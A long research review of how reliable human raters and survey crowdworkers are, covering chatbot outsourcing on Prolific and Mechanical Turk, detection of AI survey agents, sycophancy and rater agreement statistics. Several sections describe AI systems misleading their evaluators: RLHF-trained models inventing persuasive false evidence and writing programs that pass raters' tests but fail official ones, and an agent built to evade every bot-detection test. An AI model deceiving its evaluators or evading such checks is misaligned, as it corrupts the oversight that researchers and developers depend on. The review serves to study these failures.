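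An AI agent can now complete an entire survey in the browser on its own. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for such agents on seven platforms. Their most effective test flagged typing that was too fast, too even or too sparse for a person. Other tests used instructions in transparent text, which only an AI would read, and questions that an AI can answer but people ordinarily can't. The researchers also gave the survey to 211 people in person, and at least one of the five best tests wrongly flagged 2.4% of them as AI.

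| Data collected | Platform | Task | Suspected of using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Mechanical Turk | Summarising medical abstracts | 33–46% | Veselovsky and colleagues |
| Mid-2023 | Prolific | Summarising scientific abstracts | 33–35% | *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* |
| May–July 2025 | Prolific | Three studies with written answers | About 9% | *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* |
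| July–August 2025 | Prolific | Five-minute survey about drones | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
| July–August 2025 | Mechanical Turk | The same survey | 84% | Xu and Malkin |
| Published October 2026 | Prolific | Survey with tests for AI agents | 6% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Published October 2026 | Mechanical Turk | The same survey | 41% | Zhang and colleagues |

These figures don't show that AI use on Prolific fell after 2023, because the tasks differed. Summarising a dense abstract is tedious and a chatbot does it well, whereas writing a sentence or two about drones takes little effort. The last two rows mainly count agents and would miss many people who used a chatbot to write part of an answer. Prolific's 6% is not reliably higher than the rate among people the researchers watched in person.

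The gap between platforms is much harder to dismiss, because Xu and Malkin gave both groups the same survey and required the same approval ratings. Each group had only about 50 people, but the difference between 84% and 8% is far too large to be chance. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that some were working together or that one person had several accounts.

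Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a more reassuring, Prolific-funded study. The study flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had built an agent that could pass as a survey respondent, objected that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and had not let outsiders test its detection tool. Zhang and colleagues' independent study also found few agents on Prolific and many on Mechanical Turk, but it found more of them on most of the other platforms it covered, with failure rates of up to 20%.

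The highest figures come from Mechanical Turk, which closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). On the same day, companies lost the option to send labelling and review work to the same crowd through two other Amazon services, SageMaker Ground Truth and Augmented AI. In its notice, Amazon attributed the decision to an unspecified "assessment", according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). Mechanical Turk's workers may have taken their habits to other platforms.

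### Outsourcers who score higher

*Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* covers three studies in which participants suspected of outsourcing their work to chatbots did better than everyone else, by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a gap that large puts the average suspected outsourcer ahead of about 93% of the other participants. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the summaries that a classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the important keywords from the original abstract, compared with 31% for the others. Employers usually look for disengaged workers among those who do badly, so they could miss workers who outsource their tasks to AI.

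Screening raters with gold items can favor those who submit a chatbot's verdicts over those who do their own work. Suppose a rater must judge at least 16 of 20 gold items correctly to keep the job. An honest rater who is right 60% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing, while a rater who submits the verdicts of a chatbot that is right 85% of the time has an 83% chance. The employer would probably dismiss the honest rater and keep paying the other a human wage for labels it could buy from an AI for much less.

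Outsourcers sometimes score lower, though. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the suspected AI users correctly answered a multiple-choice question about a paragraph they had just read, compared with 91% of the other participants. The leading chatbots all answered it correctly. Xu and Malkin suggest that people had a chatbot write their open-ended answers and then clicked through the multiple-choice questions carelessly. The suspected outsourcers in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* were also less consistent on questionnaires, despite their high scores elsewhere.

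Xu and Malkin's study partly compares platforms, because about 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly all of the others came from Prolific. Still, a rater might well divide the work in the same way, choosing between two answers at a glance and asking a chatbot to write the justification. Gold items would catch that rater, but a rater who let the chatbot choose the answer would go undetected and even be rewarded.

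Preventing outsourcing does not necessarily restore effort. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting for another group on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% still used AI. Roughly another 29% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open-ended question or "traffic jam" to one about data policy. On Prolific, people whom researchers had directly asked not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords. If a rater outsources an item because it is too difficult, the rater still can't judge it when the chatbot is blocked.

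AI use also makes answers more alike. Sixteen of Xu and Malkin's 46 suspected AI users named a scientist or technologist, most often Alan Turing, when asked whom they would like to have dinner with. Only one of the other participants did. Raters who consult the same chatbot would probably also share its mistakes, which is another reason to distrust high agreement.

### From writing text to choosing an answer

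Companies and researchers hire crowdworkers to judge AI outputs. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowdworkers. Of those 100, 58 mentioned evaluating model outputs, the most common purpose, and 44 had noticed workers using AI. But in the studies that measured AI use, participants wrote summaries or answered surveys, and none had to choose between two model outputs.

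*Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research*, a review, describes writing-heavy tasks as the most vulnerable, and supervised work or work by people with verified identities as less so. A chatbot saves a crowdworker several minutes on a summary, but for a comparison, copying a prompt and two long answers into a chatbot takes longer than clicking at random. Raters who just want to finish a comparison therefore have little reason to use a chatbot, while those who want to be right or need to pass gold items have more, especially on difficult items. This is an inference from the incentives, since these studies did not compare items within people's competence with items beyond it. Xu and Malkin found that doubling a survey's length did not increase AI use on Prolific.

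Comparisons that raters outsource to AI would also be harder to detect. A click leaves no text to check against keystrokes, and photographing the screen leaves no record of copying. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed AI use, 28 cited unusually fast work as a sign. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others (a median of about ten minutes versus six), though that difference could be due to chance.

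Browser agents might let raters outsource comparisons with almost no effort, though commercial agents don't always cooperate. When Xu and Malkin tried three of them on their survey in February 2026, Google's Gemini refused every time. Anthropic's Claude often completed the survey, but refused all 30 times when it included a request for answers from real people. Perplexity's agent completed seven of 30 surveys with that request. The agents usually admitted to being AI when asked. An expert who knew the tests in advance supplied Zhang and colleagues with an agent that evaded every test it attempted, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1. That cost would not deter a rater who earns $50 for an hour of comparisons and pays a flat monthly fee for a chatbot.

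An employer could ask raters to justify each choice in writing, which would give the keystroke methods typing to analyze. But people seem most inclined to outsource this kind of task. If only some choices required a justification, such as marking an answer as factually wrong, raters might avoid those choices, as Beck and colleagues' participants avoided rejecting a figure when they then had to find the correct one.

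## Tests of raters on answers they cannot easily check

When a rater approves a wrong answer, the label doesn't show whether they skipped checking it or checked and still couldn't tell it was wrong. Researchers can learn more by recording how people judge outputs that the researchers already know to be right or wrong. Most participants in these studies judged AI outputs, as raters do, though some had an AI's help and others only decided whether to trust an answer.

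### Raters before and after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder to catch. They trained two small models with RLHF, then had people judge outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

In the reading task, 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers to questions about long passages. Each answer argued for one of two options, and the reader had three minutes to decide which was right. In the programming task, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and could run it on their own inputs. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's official tests, which averaged 34 per problem.

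For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots.

| Task | Wrong outputs approved, before and after RLHF | All verdicts that were mistaken, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on similar verdicts | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
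| Reading, trained on Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after RLHF, but people approved them more often. In the first row, readers ended up wrong on 58.5% of the answers. They would have been wrong on about half if they had guessed, so the arguments must have persuaded some of them to choose the wrong option.

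After RLHF, the model that answered reading questions invented more convincing evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. Incorrect programs became more tangled in their logic and often passed every test the rater thought of. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones.

### How hard the raters tried

Before the main study, Wen and colleagues removed the raters most likely to shirk. After practice rounds they kept 35 of 45 readers, dropping those with very low accuracy and especially those who agreed with whatever the model argued. They kept 10 of 20 programmers, dropping people who were careless or submitted what looked like ChatGPT's work. The study therefore shows how people perform when an employer has screened for disengagement, but it can't show how common disengagement is.

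The remaining raters seem to have worked about as hard on outputs from before and after RLHF. Programmers spent an average of 558 seconds per program after RLHF, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. Tests are better evidence of effort than time is, because time can pass without any work being done. The readers' times are weak evidence of effort, since they used the full three minutes in both cases.

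Equal effort may still be too little, though. In a pilot study, programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. A student who knows Python could presumably write a harder test, so this was partly a shortcut. Wen and colleagues reproduced this shortcut in training by rewarding the model whenever a program passed the two easiest official tests, so RLHF taught the model to pass roughly the checks that raters made.

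The readers mainly lacked time. A typical passage had about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which takes about 15 minutes to read. In three minutes, a reader could look up a quotation but not check whether the rest of the story contradicted it. Too little time is also a lack of competence, but an employer could fix it more easily than a lack of medical training.

Correct verdicts paid more in both tasks. Readers earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, so a reader who guessed would average $2.25, only 75 cents less than one who was always right. Programmers also had to state their confidence:

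| Stated confidence | Pay if right | Pay if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $9 | $1 |
| 75% | $4 | $2 |
| Unsure | $2 | $2 |

If a programmer has a chance p of being right, claiming full confidence pays 1 + 8p dollars on average, claiming 75% pays 2 + 2p, and "unsure" pays 2. For a programmer with no idea (p = 0.5), that makes $5, $3 and $2, so picking a verdict at random and claiming to be certain pays the most.

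Wen and colleagues wanted to discourage raters from answering "unsure", and they warn against treating the stated confidence as a real probability. Pay does not fully explain the programmers' answers, since most of the additional wrong programs they approved after RLHF had a confidence of 75%, not 100%. Still, a company that paid raters this way would turn honest abstentions into guesses that it could not identify afterwards.

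### Problems with the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the study's code and found serious problems. During RLHF, the reading model received only about the first tenth of a typical story, too little to answer roughly 87% of the questions. The reward model received none of the story. Neither model could learn much about which answers were right, so the obvious way to score better was to give answers that sounded right. In the programming task, the study's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

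Chandna and colleagues then reran the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both models the whole story, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. RLHF now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The original result may therefore also have depended on the older model. According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen's team regards the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators often can't read everything either.

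The criticism seriously weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading. It does less to weaken the findings about raters, which Chandna and colleagues did not retest. People with the same time and pay approved many more wrong answers when the answers were more persuasive, and how the answers became persuasive matters little to that finding. The exact percentages come from tests of two small models that are now well out of date.

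### More time and better pay

Lack of time may explain why Wen's readers did poorly, but people with ample time also struggled with GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that David Rein and colleagues published in 2023. Well-paid people with advanced training in a different science, who could use the web freely, spent over half an hour per question on average and got 34% right. Guessing among the four options would have got 25%, and experts in the relevant field got about 65%.

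This suggests that competence limited the participants. Half an hour is ten times what Wen's readers had, the pay gave participants a reason to use it, and specialists did almost twice as well on the same questions. But the question writers were trying to stump people who had search engines, so ordinary rating items should be easier. The participants were also answering questions, not judging an AI's answers. A worked answer can help a rater by showing a step they can check, or mislead them by being persuasive.

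*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) came closer to assisted rating. Each of 192 online participants answered four questions, each with two possible answers, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Working alone, they were right 55% of the time. They then questioned a chatbot, GPT-3.5, which they knew was right most of the time. Its initial answers were right on exactly three of each person's four questions.

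After about seven minutes per question, participants were right 71% of the time, slightly but significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by accepting every initial answer from the chatbot. The initial answer was wrong in 192 cases, and participants reached the right one in 72 of them. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot had changed its answer. In another 40, the participant had noticed a contradiction in its replies or worked out the answer from them. Participants' own reasoning therefore corrected about a fifth of the chatbot's mistakes, even though the instructions had suggested ways to cross-examine it.

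Half of the participants knew that they could earn a £6 bonus, and this had no significant effect on their accuracy. To earn it, a participant had to question the chatbot well enough that another AI, by imitating the conversation, became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions. Nobody managed this, and participants might reasonably have ignored the bonus.

Jain and colleagues tried a more direct bonus for accuracy in their fact-checking task. The bonus did not raise raters' overall accuracy, with or without AI assistance, or reduce over-reliance on the assistant. It did appear to help on harder items, though barely significantly (p = 0.049). As with the bonuses for crowdworkers, the lack of an overall effect doesn't by itself show that raters lacked competence.

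On the most difficult material, even specialists who know the intended answer may not accept it. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) introduced a methodological flaw into descriptions of published machine-learning experiments, typically by changing about 2% of the text. People with graduate training in the field reviewed 210 pairs of original and altered descriptions. After seeing which version had been altered and why, they agreed that the flaw was real and consequential in 166 cases (79%), but in only 66% of the pairs that three strong AI models had all failed.

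Only one reviewer checked each pair, so some of the disagreement may be the reviewer's mistake. But an employer who made gold items from such pairs would probably fail some raters for reasonable judgments, most often on the items that matter most for supervising strong models.

### What raters go by instead

A rater who can't verify an answer can still see how it is written. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested how much tone matters (*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, 2023). They instructed several models to write cautiously or authoritatively and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors in the outputs. The researchers checked some of the outputs themselves for comparison.

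| Instruction to the model | Outputs with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | Outputs with factual errors, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported over half as many errors as the researchers did in the cautious outputs, but less than a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. The researchers checked only about 60 outputs in each style, so their percentages are rough, but the gap is large. (The table leaves out answers in which the model refused to help.)

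The crowdworkers could probably have found many of the mistakes with more effort, so these results reflect both limited competence and limited effort. In a related experiment, they marked down responses written for a different prompt more than 97% of the time, which suggests they were paying attention, but such mismatches are very easy to spot. The instructions told them to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, but their pay implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair of outputs, while also looking for several other kinds of error.

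More assertive outputs also got higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of this correlation may arise because people describe good answers as assertive. When Hosking and colleagues varied the tone, the authoritative outputs scored only slightly higher than normal ones, while the cautious ones scored worst. Crowdworkers also preferred longer outputs, until the outputs became repetitive.

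Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, tested the effect of an AI's wording by leaving out its answer. Bilingual participants saw a hard geography question and the first few words of the AI's reply, such as "I think it's", and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They often relied on replies that opened confidently in all five languages. They were also more likely to disregard an expression of doubt in Japanese than in English, perhaps because Japanese speakers use such expressions more often.

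This trust was partly misplaced. When the researchers had GPT-4o state its confidence in its answers, about 15% of its most confident answers were wrong. The figures for two Llama models were 39% and 49%. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so Answer A about warfarin can seem sure without saying "definitely". These participants were deciding whether to trust an AI, not rating it, and they could always choose to look up the answer.

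Raters may also favour answers that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using GPT-4 to describe each pair of responses in terms of 23 features. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which response raters chose. But each feature, with the others held constant, changed a response's chance of being chosen by at most about six percentage points.

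For 266 misconceptions, crowdworkers in the same paper's experiment chose between a response that persuasively endorsed the misconception and one that corrected it with an explanation. They usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognise. They did not hold these beliefs, or at least had not stated them, so flattery is unlikely to explain why they sometimes chose the endorsement. More likely, they did not know the answer and could not look it up online, although the experiment did not measure effort.

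A follow-up at Meta, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters' preference for agreeable responses is often justified. The study used an AI grader to score how much each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one.

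| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The preferred and rejected responses were most often equally agreeable. When the user had a fact right, raters were usually correct to prefer agreement. The 23.4-point figure for Chatbot Arena is worrying, since people there vote on answers to their own questions and may enjoy hearing that they were right in an argument. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) likewise reports that users in earlier experiments rated sycophantic responses higher in quality. Paid raters usually have less at stake, and the two datasets from recruited annotators show much less preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee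 and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators both matter.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

A better test would show all raters the same outputs and independently vary what they are told about the model, how they are paid, and how well they can judge the items.

Suppose the outputs are answers about drug interactions, and half are wrong. Some raters are told that the model passed a medical licensing exam, and others that it sometimes invents interactions. Both can be true of the same model, so the researchers don't need to lie. All raters get a flat rate, and half of each group also gets a bonus for correct verdicts. A random half of the raters receives a reliable table of drug interactions. This is better than the simpler method of comparing pharmacists with laypeople, because pharmacists may also take more pride in the work or expect better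 pay. Before the main task, everyone judges similar items with generous time and pay and no information about the model, which gives an estimate of c, their accuracy at full effort.

If praise for the model cuts the share of items that each rater works on from 90% to 50%, the earlier formula for accuracy gives the percentages below.

| Raters | Accuracy after a warning | Accuracy after praise | Judgments needed per group to detect the difference |
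|---|---|---|---|
| With the table (c = 0.9) | 86% | 70% | About 100 |
| Without the table (c = 0.55) | 54.5% | 52.5% | Nearly 10,000 |

(The last column assumes independent judgments and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.)

All the raters disengaged to the same extent, but this barely affected the accuracy of those without the table. An experiment on people who can't judge the items would therefore probably find that neither praise nor bonuses affect accuracy, even if both greatly affect effort. This is a reason not to take the failed bonuses in Recchia and colleagues' study as evidence that people were trying their hardest. Researchers would need to measure effort more directly, for example by recording which sources raters opened and whether they gave the same verdict when shown an item again.

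The mix of right and wrong outputs would help distinguish deference from guessing. If half of the outputs are wrong, a rater who approves everything and a rater who flips a coin will both be right about half the time, but the first will approve all of the wrong outputs and the second only about half of them. Unlike Wen's programmers, raters should also be able to answer "I can't judge this" and be paid less than for a right verdict but more than for a wrong one.

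Several studies contain part of this design. Dell'Acqua told some recruiters that their AI was more accurate and others that it was less accurate, but the AI's recommendations differed as well. Jain and colleagues varied the pay of people doing real rating work. Recchia and colleagues varied who knew about a bonus, but told everyone the same thing about the chatbot. In *When Thinking Pays Off*, 180 people classified distorted images with an AI's help, and some bonuses applied only when the AI was unsure. The researchers knew in advance which images people classified more accurately than the AI and which less accurately, so they had a measure of competence for each item. But everyone saw the AI's confidence, and the task needed no special knowledge. None of these studies gave people identical AI outputs with different descriptions of the model, though that would be the cheapest part of the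 experiment to run.

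## Audits of preference data and reports from rating workplaces

Unlike researchers running experiments, a company training a model usually doesn't know which outputs are wrong. Auditors therefore look for signs of careless or uninformed rating in the labels, and journalists interview the raters. Nearly all of these raters were rating AI outputs rather than receiving AI advice, so this evidence is more direct than that from most experiments, but harder to interpret.

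### How often raters agree

Studies usually measure agreement by how often two raters choose the same output from a pair. Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% for the raters who labelled the training data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model, and 77.3% for a second group whose labels they did not use in training. The second group had not taken the screening test, so screening did not visibly raise agreement. Researchers on an earlier summarisation project agreed with one another 73% of the time.

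*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) by Bai, Jones and colleagues, Anthropic's first large RLHF study, found that the company's researchers and its crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of roughly 320 comparisons. The researchers had chosen crowdworkers by the quality of the conversations they wrote, not the quality of their labels, because they expected good writers to be good judges. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check many facts. Crowdworkers often preferred answers containing links that did not work. Testing a link takes seconds and no expertise, so this looks more like the kind of low effort the researchers had expected than like low competence.

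These percentages flatter the raters, because two people flipping coins would agree half of the time. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are two statistics that correct for this. In simple cases both amount to

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If both options are equally popular, 72.6% becomes 0.45 and 63% becomes 0.26.

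Agreement between raters varies widely across newer datasets. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, of 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used specialists for science, programming and foreign languages, reports more than 0.8 in every subset. Better raters may explain some of the difference, but dataset builders can also raise kappa by dropping outlying labels before they calculate it, so these figures are poor evidence of how much raters improved.

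Even the choice of statistic can change the conclusion about whether raters agree. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three raters' scores had correlations of about 0.17, which the researchers first described as low but positive agreement. Krippendorff's alpha for the same scores was 0.014, practically zero. Correlation ignores differences in how people use a scale, and here one rater's average score was 4.35 while another's was 2.86. Asking raters to compare two outputs avoids this problem because they don't use a scale.

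### Why the same agreement can have different causes

In each of the invented cases below, two raters agree 68% of the time on a two-way choice.

| What the raters do | Two raters agree | One rater repeats their own choice later |
|---|---|---|
| Taste: 80% like the brief answer and 20% like the detailed one | 68% | 100% |
| Guessing: 60% always see which answer is better and 40% flip a coin | 68% | 80% |
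| Hard items: everyone sees the better answer on 36% of items and flips a coin on the rest | 68% | 68% |
| Shared deference: 80% choose a confident wrong answer and 20% catch the error | 68% | 100% |

Asking raters to rate the same items again separates the two middle cases from the others, but the employer needs to know the right answer to tell a real difference of taste from shared deference.

Retests are rare, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small retest. Ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and chose the same side 68.0% of the time. They were less consistent where they had originally preferred one answer only slightly. Raters could also answer "about the same", so a forced choice would probably have given a somewhat higher figure. Still, these raters disagreed with themselves 32% of the time, while InstructGPT's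 training raters disagreed with one another about 27% of the time. The tasks differed, but the comparison suggests that much of the disagreement between raters comes from inconsistent judgment rather than differences of taste.

Some disagreement between raters can come from the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. A rater who thinks A is more helpful and B is safer has to weigh helpfulness against safety to give an overall preference, and careful raters can weigh them differently.

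Ties are also hard to interpret, because a tie might mean that the answers are equally good, that the rater can't tell, or that the rater wants to move on. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) reports an alpha of 0.47 among five raters who each judged 120 pairs, after the researchers left out a sixth rater who agreed less with the others. In 63% of the disagreements, one rater called a tie and the other chose a side. When both chose a side, they agreed well.

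Researchers occasionally suggest a cause for low agreement after looking at the items. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 AI responses. Individual workers agreed only weakly with the average of the others (alpha of 0.320), while an AI judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed better with the human average (0.583). When the researchers inspected cases where the crowdworkers and o3 disagreed, they tended to side with o3. They suspected that the crowdworkers had too little knowledge or spent too little time, but could not tell which.

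High agreement by itself is no more informative than low agreement. In *TaP* (2025), human raters agreed with one another almost 80% of the time, while AI models did so more than 90% of the time. If raters secretly had chatbots make their comparisons, an employer who tracked only agreement would probably see an improvement.

### What raters read before they disagree

In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded which words raters looked at by blurring the text except where the rater moved the mouse. Three people on Prolific judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 data. The new raters agreed only modestly with one another (alpha of 0.25) and made the same choice as the original crowdworker 59% of the time.

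Raters often decided before they finished reading. They skipped more words towards the end of a response, and they skipped about 22 words of the response they rejected, compared with 16 of the one they chose. Deciding early saves time when a response is obviously bad from its first sentence, but it could be harmful when the last paragraph contains important information, such as a warfarin dose.

However, pairs of raters who disagreed read about as much as pairs who agreed, covering 57% of the words compared with 58%. They also read slightly more slowly, at 338 milliseconds per word instead of 315, and were more likely to go back and forth between the two responses. Disagreement in this study therefore looked more like indecision than skimming. An employer who removed raters for disagreeing might lose some of the people who were trying hardest.

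The responses were short, about 140 words on average, and came from models that are now very old. Having to move a mouse to reveal each phrase may also have led people to read more carefully than usual, or to stop early.

### Whether agreement falls as models improve

These datasets don't provide a clean test of whether raters agree less as models improve. Agreement might fall because the remaining mistakes are rarer and harder to see, but testing this cleanly would require the same people to rate answers from older and newer models to the same prompts. Agreement rates from different years are a poor substitute because the raters, the tasks and the statistics used to measure agreement all changed.

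The nearest evidence comes from *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), in which five people judged each response. All five gave the same judgment on about a quarter of the items. They agreed most on two baselines, random replies and rephrasings by GPT-4. Raters can evidently agree that a random reply is bad, but agreement was about equal across all the other models, with no steady decline.

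In Anthropic's 2022 data, Bai and colleagues found that their reward model predicted raters' choices less accurately when both responses in a pair scored highly. They gave three possible reasons: telling two sophisticated answers apart may require a more capable reward model, the training data contained few such answers, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores, which makes them harder to separate. None of these reasons concerns the raters' competence.

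A fall in agreement between raters would be ambiguous, because competent raters should split about evenly when both answers are excellent. Agreement could also stay high or even rise as accuracy falls, if raters respond to better models by deferring to whichever answer sounds more confident. An employer who relies on disagreement as an early warning may therefore not notice when outputs exceed raters' competence.

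### Different scores for the same item

Ghafouri and colleagues searched two public datasets for answers that people give without having an opinion. In PRISM, people scored AI responses out of 100. In PluriHarms, they rated prompts, not AI outputs, for harmfulness. The researchers counted a person's scores for two similar items as inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points. Of the similar pairs, 20% in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

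PRISM also contains exact repeats. In 44 cases, the same person gave the same response to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart, and the researchers sorted these cases by apparent cause:

- They classed 25 as non-attitudes. One rater gave a one-line reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.
- They classed 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. One rater scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive.
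- Four looked like failures to follow the task. One rater gave 47 and 1 to a response that merely repeated the prompt.
- The last case looked like a real opinion that had not settled yet.

These proportions cover only the inconsistent cases, and they depend heavily on definitions. Ghafouri and colleagues define a non-attitude partly by whether the content gives anyone a reason to have an opinion, so widely varying scores for a greeting will almost always count as one. A rater who moved the slider at random would produce the same scores. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, but passing a check doesn't prove that someone tried on every item, especially a greeting like "Hello".

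PluriHarms tested whether rewording a prompt changed its score. It included three pairs of prompts with essentially the same meaning, and 17% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The researchers attribute this to the wording. But the rater might have known too little about reactors to recognise the second request as dangerous, in which case the 0 would reflect a lack of competence rather than the lack of an opinion.

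The more consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If inconsistent raters had only added random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages. For 18.6% of prompts, removing the highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful.

That is a good reason not to assume that careless labels cancel out, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The 13 points are the gap between the two halves, so dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much. Part of the gap may also come from how people use the scale, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing people from any panel will reverse some close verdicts, so the 18.6% is most informative when compared with the share that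 reverse after removing the same number of people at random.

A consistent rater can still be wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting labels in this way would produce a better reward model. Their evidence also concerns values more than expertise. People can reasonably disagree about how harmful a prompt is, whereas a claim that two drugs don't interact is true or false.

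### Response time and stated strength

Some researchers hope to get more information from each label by using the time a rater took. In psychology experiments, people often choose faster when they have a strong preference. If raters do too, a quick choice should mean that the chosen answer is much better, and a slow choice should mean that the two answers are close in quality.

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested whether raters respond faster when their preference is stronger. They used MultiPref, which has four labels for each pair of responses, and treated agreement among the four as a stand-in for preference strength. The correlation between response time and agreement was −0.05 overall and −0.08 within a typical rater's work. Both have the expected sign, but even −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Response time was much more closely related to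 text length (+0.47).

Reward models trained to treat faster choices as stronger preferences scored 47.2% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, about the same as models trained with randomly shuffled preference strengths (47.7%). Models trained the ordinary way, which ignores preference strength, scored 52.6%. Measuring preference strength by agreement among raters instead of by time raised the score to 55.6%.

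The time recorded for MultiPref's raters also includes giving reasons and judging several separate qualities, so it is a poor guide to effort, as it was for the circuit-board inspectors. A simpler task might give a clearer result. But many companies also ask for justifications, so their time logs probably have the same problem.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer an answer is somewhat more useful. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested this on HelpSteer3 by hiding one rater's label and trying to predict it from the others. When the other raters preferred the same answer, the hidden label was more likely to match if their stated preferences were stronger. But in Kaufmann and colleagues' tests, using stated strength improved the benchmark score by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

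Developers often discard weak preferences. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the rater had chosen the weakest available preference, and Kaufmann and colleagues ignored ties, which made up 26% of the MultiPref labels they kept. This is a sensible way to reduce noise, but it discards labels from raters who admit they can't decide while keeping those from raters who are confidently wrong. It could also give raters a reason to exaggerate their preferences if they learn that weak ones are discarded.

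### Distressed raters, a hypothesis

A rater's judgment may also change during a shift. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that prolonged stress or exposure to disturbing material leads raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Models trained on their labels would then tend to give such responses, especially in conversations about distress.

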